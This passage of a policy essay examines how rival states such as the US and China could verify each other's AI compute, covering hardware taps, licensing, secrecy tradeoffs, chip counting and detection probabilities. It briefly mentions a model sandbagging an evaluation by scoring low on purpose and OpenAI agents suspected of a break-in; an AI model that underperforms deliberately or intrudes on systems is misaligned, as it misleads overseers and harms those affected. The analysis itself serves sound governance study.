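Engineers have started to combine some of these components, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two such projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps and DiFR on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of servers with Nvidia's older H100 chips inside a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers controls the testbed's test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. The results should be especially useful because researchers have mostly tested verification methods against attacks they thought of themselves.

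Cankaya's overall design for verification between rival states, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, is less advanced. It is a working draft, published to provoke experts into pointing out its mistakes. Version 0.2, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, excludes undeclared data centres on the grounds that the solution is probably more political than technical.

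The tap at the edge of the data centre also lacks a working prototype. Its designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, but a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. This gap is less discouraging given that Google has processed network traffic in software at 37 gigabits per second on one ordinary server.

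Other parts of the system need research as well as construction. Nobody has fully worked out how to tell from tapped data whether a group of chips ran only its declared work. Baker and colleagues' 2025 list of missing pieces also includes small computing clusters that two rivals could secure together, tamper-proof casings for servers, and tests that reliably expose fake training records. They found that most of these problems were getting little or no attention in early 2025. Scher expected most verification methods to need years of development, but thought that physical inspections could often replace missing technology.

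### Equipment that reports and equipment that gives permission

A power meter can monitor A's chips without controlling whether they run, but some chip security proposals require permission to run them. Under offline licensing, a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a signed licence. If B signs the licences, B can halt A's deployment by withholding the next one.

Baker and colleagues describe a version that would give B "visibility but not veto power". A would keep a small number of its own chips to approve licences, and B would monitor every message to and from them. A could license whatever it liked, but B would know about each licence. The remaining danger is sabotage. Anyone who destroyed those few chips could cut off the licences for all the others, so A would want spares in very secure places.

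The table sorts the main types of equipment by the power they could give B.

| Equipment | What B learns | Could B use it to stop A's chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Passive tap on a cable | Hashes or samples of the data | No |
| Power meter | How much electricity the chips use | No, if it can't cut the supply |
| Gateway that carries all the traffic | Hashes of what goes in and out | Yes, if B can make it fail |
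| Signed logs from the chips | What the chips ran | Only if B must approve the chips' software |
| Licences that A issues and B monitors | Which chips A has licensed | Only by sabotaging A's licensing chips |
| Licences that B issues | Which chips are asking to run | Yes |

Signed logs involve control as well as reporting, because they depend on secure boot, and somebody, at present usually the chipmaker, has to decide which software a chip will accept. Engineers might be able to transfer this authority to B, which would reassure B that A hadn't altered the logging software. However, A would then need B's approval for every update to its chips' basic software, including urgent security fixes. An arrangement without a veto would have to let A install an update immediately and show it to B afterwards, even though B couldn't rely on the logs until it had examined the new software.

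Some equipment limits what A can do without letting B stop a particular launch. Scher considers restricting the data links between groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' requests but can't efficiently join a large training run. This would still take some decisions about training away from A, so it belongs in an agreement to restrict AI rather than one that only monitors it.

### Keeping a device to reporting

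The simplest way to prevent a monitoring device from becoming a means of control is to let data flow only one way. Optical parts can pass light from A's cable to B's recorder and block anything coming back, so B can't send signals into A's network. B still needs a way to request records, but its requests can go to A's staff, who fetch the files themselves.

The devices also shouldn't have a control connection. If B can reach thousands of them over the internet, it may be able to send all of them a harmful command at once. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the devices off the internet in many cases, partly for this reason. Software updates need the same caution, since anyone who can change a device's software remotely can change what it does. Engineers from both countries could install updates on site, after both sides have read the code.

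Joint inspection lets A check that a device does only what B claims. Both countries would use the same design, keep it as simple as possible and publish it. A would scan the devices before installing them and take a random sample apart, while B would use seals and its own inspections to make sure that A hadn't altered them. If B had tampered with 1% of the devices, dismantling 300 would give A about a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with, provided its engineers could recognise the tampering.

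Finally, A's data centre should keep running if a device breaks. This is easy with a passive tap, because the optical splitter needs no electricity and A's traffic continues even if B's recorder fails. It is much harder with the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose, because every message must pass through it. A broken gateway could cut the data centre off from its users, and B might be able to cause the fault. A could protect itself with a bypass cable that takes over automatically.

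A less obvious weakness is that the gateway uses up a stock of random numbers that both countries helped to generate, so the stock would run out if B stopped contributing. To avoid depending on B, the gateway would have to use A's numbers alone and record that it had done so. A should also be wary of the same paper's suggestion that the gateway could fake occasional failures to disrupt hidden messages. Even if both sides agreed to a low failure rate, the gateway would then have a built-in way to interrupt A's service.

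A bypass also lets A escape monitoring by breaking the gateway on purpose. The agreement could require A to report every failure within hours, keep its own records while the gateway is down, and let B request extra recomputation from that period. These records would be weaker evidence because B would not have received any hashes at the time. If failures kept happening, B could fairly conclude that A was hiding something and stop sharing its own data.

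For monitoring without a veto, the agreement would have to state that A may keep its chips running while the two sides repair a broken meter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would instead require a state to switch off AI hardware whenever the treaty's technical body judged that the available checks gave too little assurance. Under such a clause, the failure of even a simple power meter could lead to a shutdown.

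## What data a rival receives and how secrets are kept out of it

A power meter gives B information that A may want to keep private, even if the meter can't switch anything off. Before installing one, the two governments must agree on what its readings should contain, who may see them, and how long anyone may keep them. Arms-control negotiators have faced the same problem for about a century, and political scientists have worked out fairly precisely when it can be solved.

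### Enough access to reassure, little enough to be safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the fear of secret cheating, a common explanation, can't fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state could prove its honesty by allowing its rival to inspect it. But inspections would also reveal other information. Inspectors who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

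Their model describes a bargain between a state that might arm and a state that monitors it. With A as the monitored state and B as the observer, an agreement has to meet two conditions:

- **Transparency:** B must be likely enough to detect a breach that A would rather comply than cheat.
- **Security:** B must not learn so much that it would rather exploit A's secrets than keep the agreement.

If d is B's chance of detecting a breach, both conditions hold only when

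d_min ≤ d ≤ d_max

The minimum rises as cheating becomes more tempting, and the maximum falls as access exposes more secrets. If B's own spies and satellites already provide the minimum, A doesn't have to grant any access.

This example uses invented numbers and a simplified version of the model. Suppose A would gain 30 units from an undetected breach and lose 20 if B caught it. A breaks even at a 60% chance of detection, since 0.4 × 30 = 0.6 × 20, so that is the minimum. B's intelligence services would catch 20% of breaches on their own. The agreement is worth 10 units to B, and every ten percentage points of added detection expose secrets worth 2 units to B if it betrays A. B can therefore gain up to 50 percentage points before betraying A is worth more than the agreement, which puts the maximum at 70%. An inspection system that raises total detection to between 60% and 70% would suit both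 sides.

If the inspected building also houses A's best training methods, and every ten percentage points of extra detection expose secrets worth 4 units, betrayal becomes worthwhile after only 25 extra points. The maximum safe detection rate then falls to 45%. Any inspection weak enough to be safe for A would leave cheating worthwhile, so no level of access works, even if both governments want an agreement.

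Coe and Vaynman show that if access exposed nothing useful, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. They also found the tradeoff in real negotiations. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure Germany stayed weaker. The most successful arms limits of that period covered large warships, which navies could count through espionage.

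The tradeoff between verification and secrecy should be worse for a secretive state whose army owns the inspected sites than for one with a free press and civilian-owned sites. By that reasoning, a given inspection might harm China more than the United States. However, the country with the better AI has more valuable methods to lose.

An agreement that doesn't limit AI changes both conditions. A has promised only to give notice and report honestly, so it has less to gain by cheating than if it had promised to stop training, and B can tolerate more doubt about A's compliance. But B also gets less from the agreement, so it has less to lose by exploiting A's secrets. The bargain may not become easier overall.

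### Technologies that are hard to tell apart

How much access B needs, and how much that access exposes, depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two characteristics. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and wider use means an inspector might see more unrelated secrets.

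| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several treaties | Warships: treaties that relied on intelligence instead of inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom-right corner a "dead zone", because B needs intrusive inspections there and A can't afford to allow them.

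A technology can move between these groups. In 1964, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States demanded inspections as part of a missile freeze. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviets were putting their missiles in underground silos and launching bigger space rockets from well-known sites. American intelligence could tell the two apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

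By contrast, three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. From the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets often asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the talks, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian systems.

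AI models look more like satellites than missiles because they have both civilian and military uses. A model that finds security holes is equally useful for repairing a network and for breaking into it, and companies and armies use similar models for many other kinds of work. Mark Daley, an AI researcher writing in War on the Rocks, places data centres somewhere between satellites and missiles. They are easy to observe from outside, but one cluster of chips may serve ordinary customers, intelligence analysts and the army.

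Monitoring that imposes no limits avoids part of this difficulty. If A must report every model above a certain size, B can check that A followed the rule without knowing whether a model is military or civilian. But B's inspectors would still be in a building full of other people's work. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept in this respect because a tour of a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

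### Three ways to share what monitors find

Two states could agree on every sensor and still disagree about who should receive the results. In Daley's reference case, the joint secretariat receives only narrowly specified records and passes on narrow findings. Companies have to keep those records in tamper-evident form under their own country's law. State B might learn that State A's declared training run matched the chip records, or that the secretariat had asked to visit a site, without learning how A trained the model.

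This would be an unusual arrangement for two rivals. Uppsala University's comparison of past inspection arrangements includes 61 that came from two-party agreements, and in 58 of them the parties inspected each other directly. They presumably trusted their own people more than a shared institution. B would have to take the secretariat's word on matters it might badly want to examine itself, and A would have to accept that some of the secretariat's staff might come from B.

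The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, shares this distrust but proposes nearly the opposite solution. Under Article X of its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a technical body would give the United States and China all the information it holds, unfiltered. The draft requires that parties be able to verify compliance to their own satisfaction and makes special allowance for independent checks by the two powers.

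The version of *Article X* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also let the treaty's agency inspect suspected sites on credible information. Whistleblowers could report to the agency confidentially, and it could reveal their identities only when strictly necessary. Even an agency designed to share everything has to protect at least these identities, or employees would have good reason not to talk to it.

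MIRI's draft can allow so much openness partly because it would stop the race. It would prohibit training runs that take more than 10^24 FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, four times that limit. Coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility, and the treaty would restrict research that might lead to superintelligence. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty.

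Because of its approval rule, the draft isn't a plan for monitoring without a veto. It acknowledges that verification risks leaking sensitive information, but defends that risk as better than a race that its authors believe could end in human extinction. A government that wants to keep racing has no reason to accept that defence.

*AI 2040: Plan A* would go further by making frontier research public. This reduces the temptation to misuse inspections, because B can't gain much by stealing what A has already published. But the leading country gives up the most, and countries or criminal groups that contribute nothing get the same research as B. Some findings, such as a way to make models much better at breaking into computers, would be too dangerous to publish.

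| Regime | What B receives | What everyone else receives | Main worry for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint secretariat | Narrow findings | Nothing, unless both states agree | Staff who leak the underlying records |
| Unfiltered sharing | Everything the technical body holds | Nothing automatically | B uses A's secrets to compete |
| Open research | Published research | The same research | A loses its lead to countries that gave nothing |

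Open research also gives B different information from the 30-day notice, since B could read all of A's research and still not know which model A's army started using last week. B would also need a way to check that A had published everything. Narrow findings fit monitoring without a veto best, because they can cover deployment and expose relatively little, but they are useful only if the filter works.

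### Filterability and the tools for it

Daley asks for "filterability", which means that the arrangement separates the answer about compliance from A's other secrets in a way that A can check. A promise that inspectors will ignore anything irrelevant gives A little protection, so A should be able to verify what a monitoring channel collected, kept, and passed on. New START, for example, allowed covers over re-entry vehicles, and the host could see for itself that inspectors had not looked under them.

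It is much less clear whether anything as reliable exists for AI. Harack, writing in Lawfare in April 2026, argued that privacy-preserving computation could let the United States and China verify each other's compliance without revealing their secrets. Daley calls it a conjecture that monitoring of frontier compute can be filtered to keep secrets from a hostile state. They disagree less than it seems, because Harack's method protects the data inside one calculation, while Daley worries about the whole arrangement, including what B can work out by combining many results with its own intelligence.

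**Managed access** is the oldest tool. A might cover equipment, fix the inspectors' route, or switch off screens while they count chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It is also hard to filter out every secret, because A can't delete what inspectors remember.

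**Retention limits** require the holder of monitoring data to delete it after a set period. They matter more for AI than they did for missiles, because records that look harmless today may reveal a great deal to a better analysis system in five years. But A can't easily confirm that B deleted every copy. A is safer keeping the original records and giving B only their hashes, which are short fingerprints that reveal any later alteration. Even then, a short retention period can let A delete evidence before B knows to ask for it. For example, if A may delete its records after 90 days (an invented figure), they may be gone by the time B becomes suspicious on day 100.

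**Zero-knowledge proofs** are a cryptographic method that lets A prove to B that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. A could in principle prove that a training run stayed under a declared size without revealing the model's design, but such proofs are still far too slow for large models.

They also work most naturally for claims that a computer can check alone. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers claims that need an outside judgment or measurement. For example, a company considering an investment in an AI-designed drug would need a laboratory test as evidence that the molecule has the claimed properties. Likewise, A could prove that its model scored 71 on an agreed test of hacking skill, but B couldn't tell from the proof whether 71 was dangerous.

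**Leakage tests** measure how much a supposedly narrow answer reveals. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but cautions that it doesn't establish that secrets can be filtered out across a whole agreement when the adversary is a state. In a simple test, a team would get everything B would receive and try to guess a secret, such as which of four possible sizes A's model is. A blind guess is right 25% of the time, so if the team is right 40% of the time after reading the reports, the reports are leaking. Daley wants such tests to cover repeated questions and data from other sources, since B would use both.

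In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them (*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026)). For a treaty, engineers from both countries would need to test each device together, because neither government is likely to accept the other's assurance that it leaks nothing.

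The two sides also have to decide what happens when a check fails. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calls for an agreed procedure of escalating disclosure that ends by attributing the failure to either a technical error or malice. B's checks won't deter A if A can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if B treats every bug as a violation. If a repeat of the check also failed, A might release the records behind it, and admit inspectors only if the records made no sense. An honest mistake would then usually reveal few of A's secrets. But B could raise doubts on purpose to see more, so A would probably want a yearly limit on escalations, like New START's limit on inspections.

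### How harmless records reveal a schedule

Filtering each report separately isn't enough, because B receives a series of them. Suppose A's weekly report to B contains only the share of its monitored chips that are training models. The share jumps from 20% to 80% when A's leading company starts a large training run and drops back when the run ends, so the series reveals the run's timing even though each number seems to reveal almost nothing about the models. B can add the company's public launch dates and get the following (invented) table.

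| Training run | Starts | Ends | Public launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Week 1 | Week 12 | Week 19 |
| Run 2 | Week 24 | Week 34 | Week 41 |
| Run 3 | Week 46 | Week 57 | Not yet |

Both launches came seven weeks after training ended, so B can expect the next one around week 64. A's 30-day notice would arrive around week 60, but B can make a good guess by week 57. B's own companies could use those three weeks to bring forward a competing launch. If the share had fallen in week 49 instead, B might have concluded that the run had failed and that A's company was in trouble.

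Daley describes several inferences of this kind. A sequence of summary reports can reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and records of when chips were out of service can show how reliable a country's computing is. B can combine either with satellite images, power use, job advertisements, research papers and shipments of equipment. Better AI makes these inferences easier, so improving a system's ability to detect undeclared training runs may also make it better at espionage.

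*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) offers some mathematical support for this worry from a different field. It studies a method of supervising AI in which systems argue about an answer under questioning, and finds that even an accurate transcript can gradually disclose hidden information while the system performs its task about as well as before. The paper also counts as disclosure anything an observer can learn when a system breaks off an exchange. Refusals could reveal information between states too. If A answers 99 requests and refuses one, B knows where to look. The paper suggests restricting access to transcripts, shortening exchanges or reporting less precisely, though each remedy needs separate analysis.

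A could send a quarterly average instead of weekly figures. That would hide the schedule, but an undeclared run might start and finish before B saw any sign of it. It might be better for the joint secretariat to keep the weekly figures and alert B only when a large run has no matching declaration. B would still learn the schedule from the required notices, because A has to declare each run before it starts and the 30-day notice is meant to disclose the launch date. A should therefore work out everything B could infer from these notices and decide whether it can accept that.

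Daley fears that the two governments, A and B, could get stuck in a loop. A worries about what B can infer from its data, so it restricts that data. B is then less certain that A is complying, and politicians in B who dislike the agreement use this uncertainty to demand more access, which makes A more worried about espionage. Daley thinks filterability and joint testing can slow this loop but not break it. He also wants any new demand for access to rest on tested evidence, which would at least make it harder for opponents of the agreement to invent a far-fetched way of cheating and insist that the agreement cover it.

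### The privacy of people who use the models

Checks on a deployed model can expose the private data of people who have nothing to do with the agreement. When the neutral data centre repeats a job to check that A recorded it truthfully, it needs the job's input and output, which might include a patient's question about her symptoms or a company's draft contract. At 300 checks a day, about 110,000 such records would pass through the centre each year, possibly on machines that B supplied. B would receive only "pass" or "fail" for each check, but users would have to trust that nobody had found a way to see more.

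Some checks need a human to look at the data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* gives the example of an AI system that drafts an assessment of whether an employee is fit for work. Her employer might want proof that the assessment is sound, but its soundness depends on a doctor's judgment. A treaty would raise this problem if it required checking that A's model gave safe medical advice, but not if it only required checking that A ran the declared model.

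Storing the data is a risk even if B never sees it. Baker and colleagues note that recomputation may require a company to keep its training data and its users' prompts. Companies often have their own reasons to keep training data, such as reusing it or tracing faults, but these reasons may not apply to prompts, and some AI companies let customers opt out of having their data stored. Monitoring could therefore create a large new archive of private conversations that hackers would want and A's own police might want too.

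*AI 2040: Plan A* includes limits on retained data, which would make such an archive smaller. But B can't check what A has deleted. Having B choose its sample quickly would partly solve this. If B had to pick records within three days, for instance, A could delete the rest on day four, and the archive would never hold more than a few days of conversations. B couldn't investigate older events, so this would suit routine checks better than a serious dispute.

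Baker and colleagues suggest another compromise. Customers with small amounts of data could declare that their use followed the rules and face no further checks. To hide a large project this way, A would need an impractically large number of customers to lie, and interviews or whistleblowers might expose them. If the exemption covered anyone using up to one chip's worth of computing (a hypothetical limit), a project on 10,000 chips would need 10,000 false declarations. However, a company might invent the customers, so somebody would have to check that they exist.

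Hashes also protect short messages less well than long ones. If a model's whole answer is "yes", B can compute the hash of "yes" and check whether it matches. A can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it, and revealing that number only if B selects the record. A tap at the edge of a data centre could still show how much traffic there was and when, even if it revealed none of the content. B could learn quite a lot from a sudden rise at three in the morning in a centre that mainly serves A's defence ministry.

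A would probably want to exempt the ministry from monitoring altogether, arguing that its prompts are state secrets, but B would be unlikely to accept that. A narrower exemption might let A withhold the ministry's prompts but still require A to declare which model the ministry uses and how much computing power it consumes. B couldn't recompute any of that work, so it would have to use power meters and its own intelligence gathering to judge whether the declaration was plausible.

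## How far a rival can believe what it is shown

State B can doubt State A's evidence because the records may be false, leave out chips that A never declared, or arrive too late to be useful. Progress on one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, accurate records from a declared data centre can't reveal a hidden one.

### Whether the records are true

Engineers know how to reduce the first doubt better than the rest. B can use hashes and recomputation to check a random sample of A's declared jobs without taking A's word for the results.

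But every check depends on something B has to accept. *Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China monitor nearly all the world's AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. Supporters call it "trustless", meaning it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the two governments would still have to trust each other's first declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. He is right that they would still need some trust, though B can test some of these more easily than others. It can take apart a sample of monitoring devices, but it has no equally simple way to test A's first declaration of its chips.

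A true record can also mislead. Suppose recomputation confirms that A's model scored 71 on a test of hacking skill. The model may have been able to score 90 but done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or A's engineers may have given it too little time. The score is therefore only a lower bound on the model's skill. B could reduce this doubt by running its own tests in a neutral data centre, but those results would also be lower bounds.

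### Looking for undeclared chips

A can open any building that B names, but it can't prove that it has no secret data centre elsewhere. Proving that one does exist can take only a single photograph. The Oxford Martin School report calls this an asymmetric burden of proof.

Counting chips solves part of the problem. If B knew how many AI chips A had ever obtained, and A could show it nearly all of them, A could be hiding only a few. Suppose A has made or bought a million chips, scrapped 40,000 and declared 930,000 (all invented figures). A has to explain the missing 30,000. But if the million-chip total could be wrong by 5%, or 50,000 chips, the gap might be a counting error, or A might be hiding as many as 80,000.

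The count would start with chipmakers' sales records. The two countries could post auditors at the few factories that make advanced AI chips and follow each new chip to its buyer. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* expects that most chips already sold are in data centres too big to hide, and that customer records from companies such as Nvidia would lead to the rest. Its author contributed some writing to the plan.

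Customer records are much less helpful once a buyer resells the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that through 2025, in breach of US export controls, smugglers took chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Many of these chips may be in ordinary Chinese data centres, and Beijing could declare them under an agreement. But if American officials knew no more than Epoch AI, their estimate of the smuggled total would have a range of more than a million H100s, and they could hardly tell an honest declaration from one that left out 100,000.

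A second estimate can help check the first. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* sets out two approaches to the question, which it calls unanswered. One adds up every chip China could have obtained by any route, and the other works backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. If the first total were far higher than the second, B would want to know what the extra chips were being used for.

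B could also check where individual chips are. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods, each ready within about a year, for confirming that exported chips stay in permitted places and that their users are genuine. A chip could report its rough location by signing messages with a secret key, so B would not have to visit. But anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

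Arms-control treaties use the term "national technical means" for the equipment with which one state watches another without its help. Satellites are the best-known example, and they can find large data centres by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 30,000 of them at full power need 21 megawatts, before cooling. A large factory can use that much, so B would have trouble identifying the site from electricity data alone. Three million H100s would need 2,100 megawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors, which would be very hard to disguise at one site. But A could spread the chips over many sites, and newer chips do the same work with less electricity.

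Intelligence agencies can recruit an employee or intercept a chip broker's messages to find what satellites miss. IFP, a US think tank, recommended in 2026 that American agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute abroad and that the government track US chip sales.

Inspecting the suspect site would turn a spy's tip into evidence that B could show to others. The inspectors would have to arrive quickly, since lorries can move chips in a few days. An underground nuclear test leaves traces that A can't remove, but at an emptied data centre the inspectors might find heavy power cables and cooling pipes, which A could explain innocently. If they found nothing, B's next accusation would carry less weight, even if the tip had been right.

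Ordinary phones and computers matter much less. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

### How much might stay hidden

Astral Codex Ten reports that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Plan A's supplement on covert projects estimates how much China could hide if the United States carried out the plan competently. It gives an 80% confidence range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute for a well-run effort that began a year before the deal and gave Washington no unambiguous evidence. The 98.5% figure appears to reflect the pessimistic end of that range, slightly rounded.

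Astral Codex Ten also applies the 98.5% to different totals, first to all existing chips and later to China's chips alone. In Plan A's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American compute at roughly 16 times China's. If that ratio still held in 2029, and the two countries owned every chip, China would have about 12 million of the 200 million.

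The table shows the hidden 1.5% for three stocks of chips. The last column shows how long the hidden chips would take to do 4 × 10^26 FLOP of training, a hundred times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, if they all worked together at 40% of their top speed.

| Stock of chips | H100 equivalents | Hidden 1.5% | Time to train the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, end of 2025 (implied by Epoch AI's median) | 2 million | 30,000 | 13 months |
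| China, 2029 (illustration) | 12 million | 180,000 | 65 days |
| World, 2029 (Plan A's scenario) | 200 million | 3 million | 4 days |

If China hid 1.5% of the world's chips in 2029, it would be hiding a quarter of its own. Whether American analysts could miss a quarter of China's chips is a very different question from whether they could miss 1.5% of them, so anyone who quotes the 98.5% figure should say that it is a percentage of the world's chips.

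Astral Codex Ten finds the remainder tolerable because Plan A calculates that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The calculation assumes that the secret project has much less compute than everybody else. Better training methods could partly make up for having less compute, and they spread easily, so Plan A tries to limit advances in methods and make AI improve mainly through more chips. An agreement that only monitored AI would not include such limits. It would also have to deal with dangers well short of a decisive advantage, such as a model that can break into a power grid.

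Rodriguez and Cox give a similar figure in their summary of the case for Plan A. They say about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. That figure reflects where companies put their chips when they have little reason to hide them. A government that expected an agreement next year might well start putting chips elsewhere.

A would have less reason to hide chips under an agreement without limits, because it could train whatever it liked openly. It might still want to keep a model for its intelligence service secret, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a one-terabyte model and answer a few users' questions. Even a count that found 99.99% of A's chips could not rule out a secret deployment of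 that size.

### What an alarm or a clean report is worth

Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is breaking the agreement. B's monitoring raises an alarm in 90% of cases with a breach and 5% of cases without one. These numbers are illustrative.

Imagine 1,000 such cases. A is cheating in 100 of them, and the monitoring catches 90. A is honest in the other 900, and the monitoring raises a false alarm in 45. That makes 135 alarms, of which 90 are real:

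chance of a breach after an alarm = 90 / (90 + 45) ≈ 67%

The remaining 865 cases produce a clean report, and A is cheating in ten of them:

chance of a breach after a clean report = 10 / (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%

An alarm therefore makes a breach likely but does not prove it. In this example, one alarm in three is false because honest behaviour is much more common than cheating. The clean report looks very reassuring only because the calculation assumes that the monitoring covers every place where A might cheat.

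Now suppose B doesn't know about one site, where half of all breaches would happen. A breach there triggers an alarm only by coincidence, 5% of the time. The overall chance of detection falls to 47.5%, and the chance of a breach after a clean report rises to 5.8%, five times as high as before.

| Share of breaches at the missed site | Chance of detection | Chance of a breach after an alarm | Chance of a breach after a clean report |
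|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 67% | 1.2% |
| Half | 47.5% | 51% | 5.8% |
| All | 5% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row B learns nothing, because its monitoring raises alarms equally often whether A cheats or not. A careful cheat would try to put B in this position. If B monitors 98.5% of A's chips, A has a strong incentive to cheat on the other 1.5%, so B's chance of catching a breach can be far lower than the share of chips it monitors.

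Repeating a check doesn't reveal breaches at a site the monitoring misses. When the monitoring covers everything and its mistakes are independent, a second clean report cuts the chance of a breach from 1.2% to about 0.1%. If half the breaches would be at a missed site, the chance never falls below 5.3%, however many clean reports B receives. B would do better to spend its next million dollars looking for other sites than checking the same one again.

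### Whether the evidence arrives in time

Even accurate and complete evidence may reach B only after a training run has finished. Suppose, for illustration, that B needs 60 days to notice unusual activity at an undeclared site, 30 to confirm it, and 7 to decide what to do, for a total of 97 days. If A were training the model in the table above on 30,000 hidden chips, B would be ready to respond almost ten months before the run ended. If A had 180,000 chips, the run would have ended a month before B was ready.

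Copying a model is even faster, since a one-terabyte model can cross a ten-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes, and a courier can carry it on a drive. Once A has made a secret copy, B can find the original data centre and still not know where else the model is, and A can't easily prove that it has deleted every copy. A may then take a few hours to put the model to use. Monitors are therefore most likely to give useful warning during the slow stages, when A is buying chips, constructing a building, or training for weeks. A large data centre takes many months to build, and satellites can photograph it throughout.

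The delay also depends on how quickly people notice problems at their own sites. OpenAI had its own logs and still took nine days to suspect its agents of the Hugging Face break-in. A rival government working from power readings is unlikely to be faster.

When B can monitor but has no veto, it needs evidence early enough to protect itself, which can be later than it would need to stop the launch. If B's engineers need 30 days to patch the power grid, finding out on the day A finishes training may be soon enough, provided A doesn't use the model for a month. Evidence found after an attack comes too late to protect the grid, but it can help B decide whom to blame, and the prospect of blame may deter A.

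### What chip counts reveal about a model

A perfect record of A's compute would still give B only a rough idea of what A's models can do. According to 80,000 Hours, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, despite the sixteenfold difference in compute. Anyone counting only chips would probably have expected a much wider gap. Chinese companies have got more out of fewer chips, and they have also had American help.

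Better algorithms make old compute thresholds and chip counts less useful. Suppose the compute needed to reach a particular level of skill falls by two-thirds every year (an invented rate). After three years, developers would need only one twenty-seventh as much. A reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, set to catch models with that skill, would miss those trained with about 4 × 10^24, and 30,000 hidden chips could do what took 810,000 when the two sides signed the agreement. They could lower the reporting threshold each year, but it would then cover many more harmless projects, and they would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving.

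The growth of inference causes a different problem, because a model can often solve harder tasks if it works on them for longer. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, explained in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that a model which used to answer in one second might now take ten, occupying its chips the whole time. Two countries could therefore train identical models and get very different results, depending on how many chips each could spare to run them, and a record of the training run would not reveal the difference.

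Training and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempted answers and learns from the ones that succeed. Writing the attempts is inference, and it can use a large share of the computation. If a power meter shows 10,000 chips running a model all night, the chips might be serving customers or generating training data for the model's successor. A could even generate the data on declared chips and train the successor on a small number of hidden ones.

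B can still learn something about scale from compute records. A country with 16 H100s can run a stolen model for a few spies, but it can't run a million copies to do scientific research. B needs tests of the model itself to find out how good each copy is.

### How much proof is enough

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about how many times a year inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors to tell earthquakes from secret nuclear tests. The Americans had once asked for twenty visits and had come down to seven. Nikita Khrushchev would accept no more than three. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal and provided for no inspections.

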